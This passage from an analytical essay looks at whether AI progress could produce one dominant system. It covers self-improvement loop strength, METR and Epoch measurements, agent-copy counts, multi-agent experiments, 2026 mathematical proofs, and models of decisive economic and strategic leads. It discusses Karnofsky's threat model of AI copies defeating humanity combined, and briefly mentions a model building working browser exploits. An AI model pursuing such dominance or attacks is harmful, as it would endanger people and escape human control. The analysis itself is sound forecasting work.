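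| Pace compared with before | Strength of the loop (*s*) | How much stronger it must be to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest estimate) | 0.07 | 13.5 times |
| 1.4 times (models from all developers) | 0.24 | 4.1 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 2.9 times (highest estimate) | 0.60 | 1.7 times |

Naam's figure looks too pessimistic about the loop if METR's main estimate is right, but it is close to what the data from all developers suggest. All of METR's figures put the loop below the level where it would sustain itself. This supports Naam's main conclusion about the present, but by a much smaller margin than he thought.

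The calculation assumes that the pace has settled. If researchers at Anthropic are still learning to use AI, part of the speed-up is a one-time gain from adopting it, and the loop is weaker than the table suggests. If recent improvements haven't yet had their full effect on research, the loop is stronger. The loop should also get stronger as AI takes over more of the work, so a factor of 2.4 might not last long. The METR note on the economics paper calls the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. It considers several possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and experiments, and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

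A loop too weak to sustain itself could still speed up progress greatly for several years. In the earlier slowing example, λ = 0.8 and β = 1.1. If human researchers had been doubling software efficiency every 12 months, and automation suddenly gave the company ten times as much research labour, progress would immediately become 6.3 times as fast. It would slow with each doubling after that, but would take almost nine doublings to return to the old pace. By then software would be about 460 times as efficient, after less than four years instead of the almost nine it would have taken at the old pace. During the first year, people would find it hard to tell this from an explosion that was going to continue.

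In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Research that is hard to score

Most measurements that show acceleration come from tasks with clear answers. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks this hides most of the difficulty. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep building its successors, each successor to bring larger gains than the last, and the process to run without losing efficiency. He expects losses at every stage and thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

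One of Lambert's reasons is that automatable research is too narrow. An agent can do very well at lowering one error score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that improves one can make another worse. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the challenge in the last stage of training is getting the final 1 to 3 percent of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI systems, and says it never changed his job. He thinks the biggest obstacle to rapid improvement is the diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, and adds that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips.

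METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain, but the task was to improve a single number, the script's running time, which is the narrow kind of work Lambert describes.

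AI does much worse on tasks where researchers have to judge the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI test.

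The best-known measure of AI progress on longer work is METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that an AI completes with 50 percent success. Forecasters often extrapolate its trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

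On an exponential trend, even ratios this large amount only to a delay. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

The trend is also less certain than it looks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Both are tenfold increases, so equal steps along a straight line on the usual chart can differ greatly in difficulty.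 This counts equally against confident predictions that an explosion is coming and that it isn't.

Lambert correctly predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, but his expectation of roughly linear progress has held up less well so far, since the pace at both Anthropic and OpenAI increased. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. But the losses Lambert describes would mostly appear later, once companies have automated the easily scored work and the remaining work limits the pace. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, partly agrees with the sceptics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has long argued that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

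### Acceleration and the size of a lead

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says he is increasingly sceptical of a safety debate that centres on such an explosion. He had earlier written, in his introduction to Naam's September essay, that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one. If he's right, AI could exceed all of humanity combined through ordinary fast progress, and the strength of the self-improvement loop would mainly affect the date.

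The shape of the curve matters more for whether one system gets far ahead. Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader on the same curve. In the accelerating example from earlier, the leader's software starts out 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. It is almost 5 times as efficient ten months before the asymptote, 21 times four months before, and about 650 times one month before. In the slowing example, the leader's software starts out 1.5 times as efficient, but only 1.13 times after ten years. So the same six-month lead could be decisive if progress accelerates and hardly matter if it slows.

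The largest of these numbers depend on the last months before the asymptote, when doublings take days. If a new generation takes at least three months, the follower is never more than two generations behind. The gap is then limited to what two generations can add, which could still be enormous.

Acceleration also can't give one company a lead over others that speed up with it. Progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up within a few months of each other, as one would expect if the methods and tools behind the acceleration are available to several developers at once. The OpenAI and Anthropic data use different scales, so they don't show which company is accelerating more.

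## Whether many AI copies add up to more than humanity

An AI no better than a skilled person could outmatch humanity if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI already has enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet.

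He asked whether such a population could defeat people in a conflict, which depends partly on whether the copies would act together. But his argument starts with a count of the copies, which can be checked separately.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

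The computing power used to train the system could run 300 million copies for a year each. If the training had taken three months, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Karnofsky points out that several hundred million copies would be over a thousand times as many as Google's staff, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

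Comparing the number of copies with the number of people understates how much work the copies can do. A copy can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. By hours, 300 million copies are equivalent to about 1.3 billion full-time workers, or a quarter of the world's working-age population.

Other forecasters have reached large numbers by similar reasoning. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects that the resources used to train a model will be enough to run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million running at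 human speed.

### Epoch AI's count of agents

Karnofsky had to guess what a human-level AI would cost to run. Epoch AI instead estimated how many of today's agents the world's chips could support (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind today's coding agents. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that is in short supply, so Epoch used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make. It then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

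By this method, the chips could run 30 to 170 million agents using the best models, according to the summary in Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (October 2026). With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, they could run about 1.9 billion. The table converts the estimates into hours, assuming people work 40 hours a week.

| Group | Number | Hours a week | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
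| Karnofsky's copies, for one year | 300 million | 50 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Agents that use the best current models | 30–170 million | 6–29 billion | 140–720 million |
| Agents that use a cheap model | 1.9 billion | 320 billion | 8 billion |
| Everyone of working age, if all worked full time | 5 billion | 200 billion | 5 billion |

On the cheap model, AI could therefore log more working hours than all of humanity. This depends on several assumptions:

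- All the memory goes into AI chips, and companies have all the chips running. Li and Bye warn that building data centres could take longer.
- Every chip runs agents, with none left for training or experiments. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20 percent of computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the cheap agents match 1.6 billion workers, and the best ones match 28 to 144 million.
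- The agents work day and night and never run out of useful things to do.
- An hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's. Agents can work much faster than people, but the quality varies.

The estimate leaves out chips from before 2025, which makes it slightly too low.

The assumption about useful work depends partly on price. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the computing power would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, while the leading developers are on course for revenues of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell that much work, developers would need customers to spend much more than the trend suggests, or prices would have to fall. Prices are falling quickly. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year for three years. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for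 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. For now, developers seem more likely to run short of chips than of work.

The number of possible agents is also growing faster than computing power. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while computing power rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips are often better at running models than their raw speed suggests, so Epoch built a separate index to measure this (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

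If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year after 2027, agents running on today's best models would match 5 billion full-time workers in 2029 or 2030. At 2.6-fold a year, they would do so in 2030 or 2031. Companies will want newer models by then, and these may need more chips per copy. But Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the growth of effective compute continued for another decade, each copy that can run today could be replaced by more copies than there are people.

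AI could plausibly pass humanity in total hours of cognitive work around 2030, even without an intelligence explosion. Whether it would also produce better results than humanity is much less clear.

### Why counting heads misleads

A million agents do a million times as much as one if each does a different company's accounts, but much less than that if they all try to solve the same problem, because they repeat each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time explaining what they have found.

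Economists often describe the joint output of many agents with the exponent λ from the standard model of research. *N* agents working on one problem produce *N*^λ times the output of a single agent. The table shows how much this multiple depends on λ.

| Number of agents | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 63,000 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 1.9 billion | 26 million | 44,000 | 72 |

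With λ at 0.2, a million agents are worth only 16 working separately, and Epoch's whole population of cheap agents is worth 72.

People get in each other's way too, so this doesn't automatically favour humanity. Suppose λ is 0.2 for both groups and there are ten times as many agents as people. The agents' advantage in numbers then multiplies their output by only 1.6. People who were 1.6 times as productive individually would match them, and so would a much smaller group of slightly better AIs. The lower λ is, the more the outcome depends on how good each member is.

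A large population can also divide its work among many problems. If λ is 0.5, 100 million agents on a single problem produce 10,000 units of output. If they split into 10,000 teams of 10,000 agents, each team produces 100 units on its own problem, for a total of a million. A large population therefore helps much more with progress in many fields at once than with one very hard question. This matters because a superintelligence has to be far ahead in virtually every field.

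Many jobs have steps that must happen in order, which limits how much adding agents can help. The formula leaves out this limit and always predicts some gain from more agents. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a job as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps of an hour each, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 50. One agent needs 1,000 hours, while a thousand or even a billion agents need at least 50. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a similar limit to the usual model of self-improving AI. An explosion then also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit.

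### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents, giving both the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the video game Minecraft. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In the second, they debated as equals. In the third, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked it. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

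On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, against 0.349 for a single agent, an improvement of 81 percent. One agent could study regulatory filings while others looked at different parts of the question. On the Minecraft tasks, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 0.568. Teams with a coordinator scored 0.282, and agents that worked separately scored 0.170. To make a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages.

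On the other tasks, teams mostly made small gains or losses. They tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of a set of tasks, because there was less left to gain and coordination took just as much work. Mistakes also spread more easily without a coordinator. By one measure, based on the extra work caused by coordination failures, separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. The effect on the final answers was much smaller, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

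These results show that dividing a fixed budget among several agents often wastes it. They don't show what happens when a company adds a thousand agents and enough chips to run them all, the case that matters for Karnofsky's argument. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each. Kim, Gu and colleagues could predict the best kind of team in 87 percent of new cases, but their formula explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores.

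*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. The tokens used per agent fell until there were around eight agents, then rose as coordination used more tokens. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, so larger teams may still have finished sooner or built something better.

Part of the problem in Kim and Gu's experiments may be that people designed the teams. Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, expected that groups of agents would need careful design to work well, as companies do. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he says he was wrong and that organising work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do". An AI that can choose its own organisation could give the financial analysis to a team and the Minecraft wall to one agent. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika go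 further and suggest that general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that together can do more than any one model.

Copies of a model could also share knowledge in a way that human teams can't. Human experts have to compress what they know into words, and so do today's agents when they send each other messages. Genewein and colleagues note that identical AIs could instead share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that experience makes to their parameters. If that worked well for agents, one copy's year of practice would benefit all of them. But copies are also likely to share blind spots, so a hundred people from different backgrounds may notice an error that a hundred copies of one model all miss.

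### Faster answers and harder problems

Toby Ord tried to estimate λ for groups of agents, or swarms. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord treats a swarm as another way to spend more computing power on an answer. In the data he used, four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent. Because they worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time, which would make four agents worth two and λ equal to 0.5.

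More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A million agents would then achieve as much as one agent with 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about swarms. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that adding agents mostly speeds up work and does much less to make harder problems solvable. He says the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. In one of his examples, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship is a power law, the exponent is about 0.1. This isn't a clean measurement of λ, because experiments also need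 chips and the extra tokens may have made each experiment better.

Ord and Naam could both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a tenfold increase in tokens raises an agent's score on a hard test by 10 points. If λ is 0.5, ten agents are worth about three times the tokens of one agent and gain 5 points. A million agents are worth a thousand times the tokens and gain 30 points, so the thousandfold increase in effective work and the 30-point gain would be the same result on two scales.

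Naam's pattern also has a statistical explanation. Suppose many agents try a problem independently, the quality of their answers follows a bell curve, and someone keeps the best one. The best of 100 answers will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million will be about 4.9. Using ten thousand times as many agents less than doubles the best answer's distance above the average, and even that gain requires someone who can tell which answer is best.

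Naam acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that the returns may change. His charts extend the measured curves to a billion agents, far more than anyone has tested on hard problems, so the values at that end are little more than guesses.

### Problems that had occupied whole fields

In 2026, AI solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. These results are the best evidence that AI can beat humanity's combined efforts on a hard problem, and some of them involved many agents.

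On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

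Two other projects dealt with theorems that people had already proved. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a version that a computer could check. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

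OpenAI used a far larger group of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Davenport (2026) puts the number at about 10,000 in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to meeting Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence, which is to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Nobody organised such a group to work on the hypothesis, but mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years. The proof still doesn't show AI outperforming humanity on its own, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way.

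### How much the numbers contributed

The two formalisations used surprisingly few agents. If "dozens" means 50, the classification took 1,200 agent-days, which is as many hours as one person would work in about 14 years of full-time employment. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took about six years' worth. These projects needed a model good enough to do each piece reliably and enough copies to finish in weeks instead of years, which was far fewer than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions.

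In the Riemann proof, the model's own ability seems to have mattered most. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof's length is a poor measure of how much thought it required, because a version with 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, followed five days later.

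The Navier–Stokes result is the best evidence that running many copies helps. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith says that many people attribute it to a large swarm. But it is hard to tell how much the swarm contributed. A VentureBeat headline on the result noted that OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in its coding agent, Codex. To separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of the model, OpenAI could give the same problem to 10,000 copies of an older model, and to one copy of the new model with as many tokens as the whole swarm used.

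Something like the first test has already happened. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that GPT-4's developer could have run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel. So large numbers of copies have been possible since 2023, but the great mathematical results came only in 2026, with much better models. This is good evidence that having many copies wasn't enough, though the number of copies may still have mattered once the models were good enough.

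A better model can make running many copies useful on problems where copies of an older model would almost certainly fail. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, independent of the others. If each agent makes one attempt, 100 agents have a 1 percent chance of solving it and 10,000 agents have a 63 percent chance. The chance rises almost in proportion to the number of agents until success becomes likely. But if an older model has only a one in a billion chance per attempt, 10,000 copies of it have a 1 in 100,000 chance.

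### Why mathematics may be a favourable case

The calculation works only if something can recognise the one correct attempt among 10,000, which a program such as Lean can do in mathematics. The checker also removes much of the difficulty that Kim and Gu found in teams, since an agent's mistake can't pass unnoticed into the next agent's work. A long proof also divides easily into smaller results, which different agents can prove separately once they agree on the exact statement of each result.

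The two formalisations were especially suitable because the human proofs already existed and gave the agents a detailed plan. Most of the work was to fill in and check its steps. Some software projects have similar advantages. Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, was translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The original program shows what the new one should do, and automatic tests can compare them.

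Most of what humanity does has no such checker. If ten thousand agents each wrote a plan for reforming a health service, a brilliant one could easily go unnoticed among thousands that look just as good.

Laboratory science falls in between, because experiments can check the answers but are slow and expensive. Clark describes SciUniverse, a test of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, such as preparing samples, running instruments and interpreting measurements. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3 percent of them, at about $41 per task. Better models will probably raise that score, but Clark also quotes researchers at DeepMind who expect AI scientists to be limited mainly by physical resources and testing, and much less by a lack of promising ideas. They propose a market to decide which experiments get the scarce equipment. Even a million agents with many hypotheses each would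 still have to wait for the same instruments.

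## Whether the leading developer can keep and widen its lead

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Stewart reports that the previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The argument for a single winner depends on a lead like this lasting and growing until no rival can close it.

The index accounts for how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates models of similar ability, so a model can get a score without being run on every benchmark. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead equaled about four months of progress.

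### First place in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts these two models at the top of the ECI. Google is close behind. In October, its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, while GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first with 169.

Which developer leads depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness. It set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's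 Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Software engineering probably matters more than most fields to a developer using its AI to widen its lead, because so much AI research is programming.

A new model took first place about eight times between January and November 2026, based on Epoch's scores and release dates. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro led in turn until June. Anthropic's Fable 5 led next, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

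The count of lead changes is approximate because Epoch AI revises old scores and some of the leads were tiny. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. A later Epoch AI table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. The lead changed companies five times in 2026 by the June scores, but only three times by the later ones.

Models now hold first place for less time than they used to. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leading model from February 2024 to mid-2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own leading model, as OpenAI did from December 2025 to June 2026, apart from two weeks in February when Google may have led. A company that stopped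 releasing models would fall behind quickly. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, that OpenAI model ranked second of 151 at its release in December 2025 and has since dropped to 44th of 242.

### How far behind the followers are

A follower's frontier lag is how many months ago the best models were as capable as its current model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, with an average score gap of 8 points. Epoch had estimated a three-month lag in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

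A gap in points doesn't convert exactly into a gap in months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close, not four. This is partly because the best score rose faster in 2026, by roughly 20 points between December 2025 and November 2026. The best score also rises in jumps, so a follower that hasn't yet matched the latest jump can be many points behind the leader, even if the leader was at the follower's level only a few months earlier.

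The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Stewart reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. That put it six to seven months behind, between two OpenAI models from March and April. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and Epoch advises caution. A model that far behind can still do damage. In another Epoch experiment, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

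The latest estimate, by the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is that Chinese models in general trail the US frontier by 4.4 to 5.3 months. It is based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but those benchmarks included few tests of mathematics and none of cybersecurity or work with very long texts. After adding Epoch's first results, scaling01 calculated an ECI score of about 155.5 for Kimi K3, between the scores of OpenAI models from February and March.

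On Artificial Analysis' index, the same method shows Chinese models lagging American ones by only 1.2 to 1.6 months. The two indexes also show opposite trends. If these continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on that index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because the other index gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short programming tasks. That seems right for judging general ability, although a developer that trails overall but is nearly level in programming could use that strength in AI research.

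Over the longer term, the gap between US and Chinese models has not steadily widened or narrowed. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

### Models that outsiders can't use

These lags compare released models, so they leave out any models the leader uses only privately. The leader can use a model for research long before selling it.

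Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes from the company's own documents. Anthropic announced it for limited use in April. The public got Fable 5, which has about the same estimated ability, on 9 June. Suppose an open-weight developer had published an equally good model on 9 October. Its lag behind the public frontier would have been four months, but its lag behind Anthropic's own staff would have been seven and a half. (It isn't certain that the February version was the same as the one Anthropic announced.)

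Followers may hold models back too, which would shrink the true gap. But scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, and that this could add another month to the Chinese lag. So open-weight and Chinese models are probably further behind than the public figures suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models, so the true gap between them could be larger or smaller than the public one.

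The forward-looking lag is the time a follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Based on the Chinese frontier's trend up to July, scaling01 expects it to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a 90 percent range of about 9 to 14 months. This is twice the backward-looking lag. The forecast uses only a few data points, and trends for individual companies have already proved unreliable. In July, Anthropic's score was rising by 25 points a year if Mythos Preview is counted, and OpenAI's by only 14, but by October the two companies were level at 169.

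### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose two developers' effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and one developer is four months behind. The leader then has

10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2

times as much effective compute. The ratio stays at 2.2 for as long as the growth rate and the lag stay the same. A lag of seven and a half months would make it 4.2. These are modest advantages. A follower that found 2.2 times as many chips could cancel a four-month lag, at least in effective compute.

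Now suppose growth is hyperbolic, so that capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to its square:

*dA/dt* = *k* × *A*²

The solution is *A* = 1/(*k* × *s*), where *s* is the number of months left before the asymptote. A follower four months behind has *s* + 4 months left, so the leader is (*s* + 4)/*s* times as capable.

| Months left for the leader | Leader's advantage, tenfold growth a year | Leader's advantage, hyperbolic growth |
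|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 2.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| Half a month | 2.2 times | 9 times |

The hyperbolic advantage is the smaller of the two until about three and a half months before the asymptote. A small advantage today is therefore weak evidence that the advantage will stay small. The same four-month lead could be harmless for years and then become a decisive strategic advantage. The advantages in the last rows may never occur, though, if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build.

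### When an economic lead feeds itself

Economic advantages can compound as well as capability. A developer or country with better AI may earn more, use the money to buy more chips, and learn more from its customers. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this process for two competing blocs, assuming that AI can already replace human labour in any job.

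The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. A fourth gap, in other capital, matters when investment adjusts slowly. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, so doubling a gap turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one.

When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, two equations decide whether the gaps grow. In simpler notation than Sytsma's, let *q* be the gap in quality and *d* the gap in use:

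*dq/dt* = *l* × *d* − *f* × *q*

*dd/dt* = *p* × *q* − *g* × *d*

Here *l* is how much the leader learns from wider use, and *p* is how much better AI increases use. The rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves are *f* and *g*. Imitation makes *f* larger, for example. The lead grows if

*l* × *p* > *f* × *g*

Suppose *f* and *g* are both 0.2 a year, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other didn't affect it. If *l* and *p* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the 0.04 product of *f* and *g*, and the follower catches up. If *l* and *p* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the leader pulls away even without an intelligence explosion. If better AI directly helps the leader widen its lead in quality, *f* becomes negative and the condition for pulling away always holds, since Sytsma assumes *g* is positive.

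A shortage of chips changes the mechanism, because the leader can use its AI only as widely as its hardware allows. Let *m* be how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and *k* the rate at which a hardware gap closes by itself (a different *k* from the one in the hyperbolic equation). When other investment adjusts quickly, the lead can then grow if

*l* × *m* > *f* × (*k* − *m*)

With *f* and *k* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.1, this requires *l* to be above 0.2. Scarce chips therefore slow the leader at first but can later protect it, because a poorer follower can't buy enough of them to catch up.

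Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different parameter values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about 21 percent, the follower caught up or was on course to. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead was growing slowly, and by year 20 the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower.

These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He drew *f* evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so a lead in quality reinforced itself by assumption in about 2,500 runs, five eighths of the total. All of those runs diverged, and they produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82 reached a hundredfold gap and more than half converged. The results are therefore more useful for showing what dominance depends on than for estimating how likely it is.

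The length of the head start mattered less than the feedback. With fast investment, a 24-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 62 percent of runs and a 3-month head start did so in 46 percent, while the share of runs that converged hardly changed.

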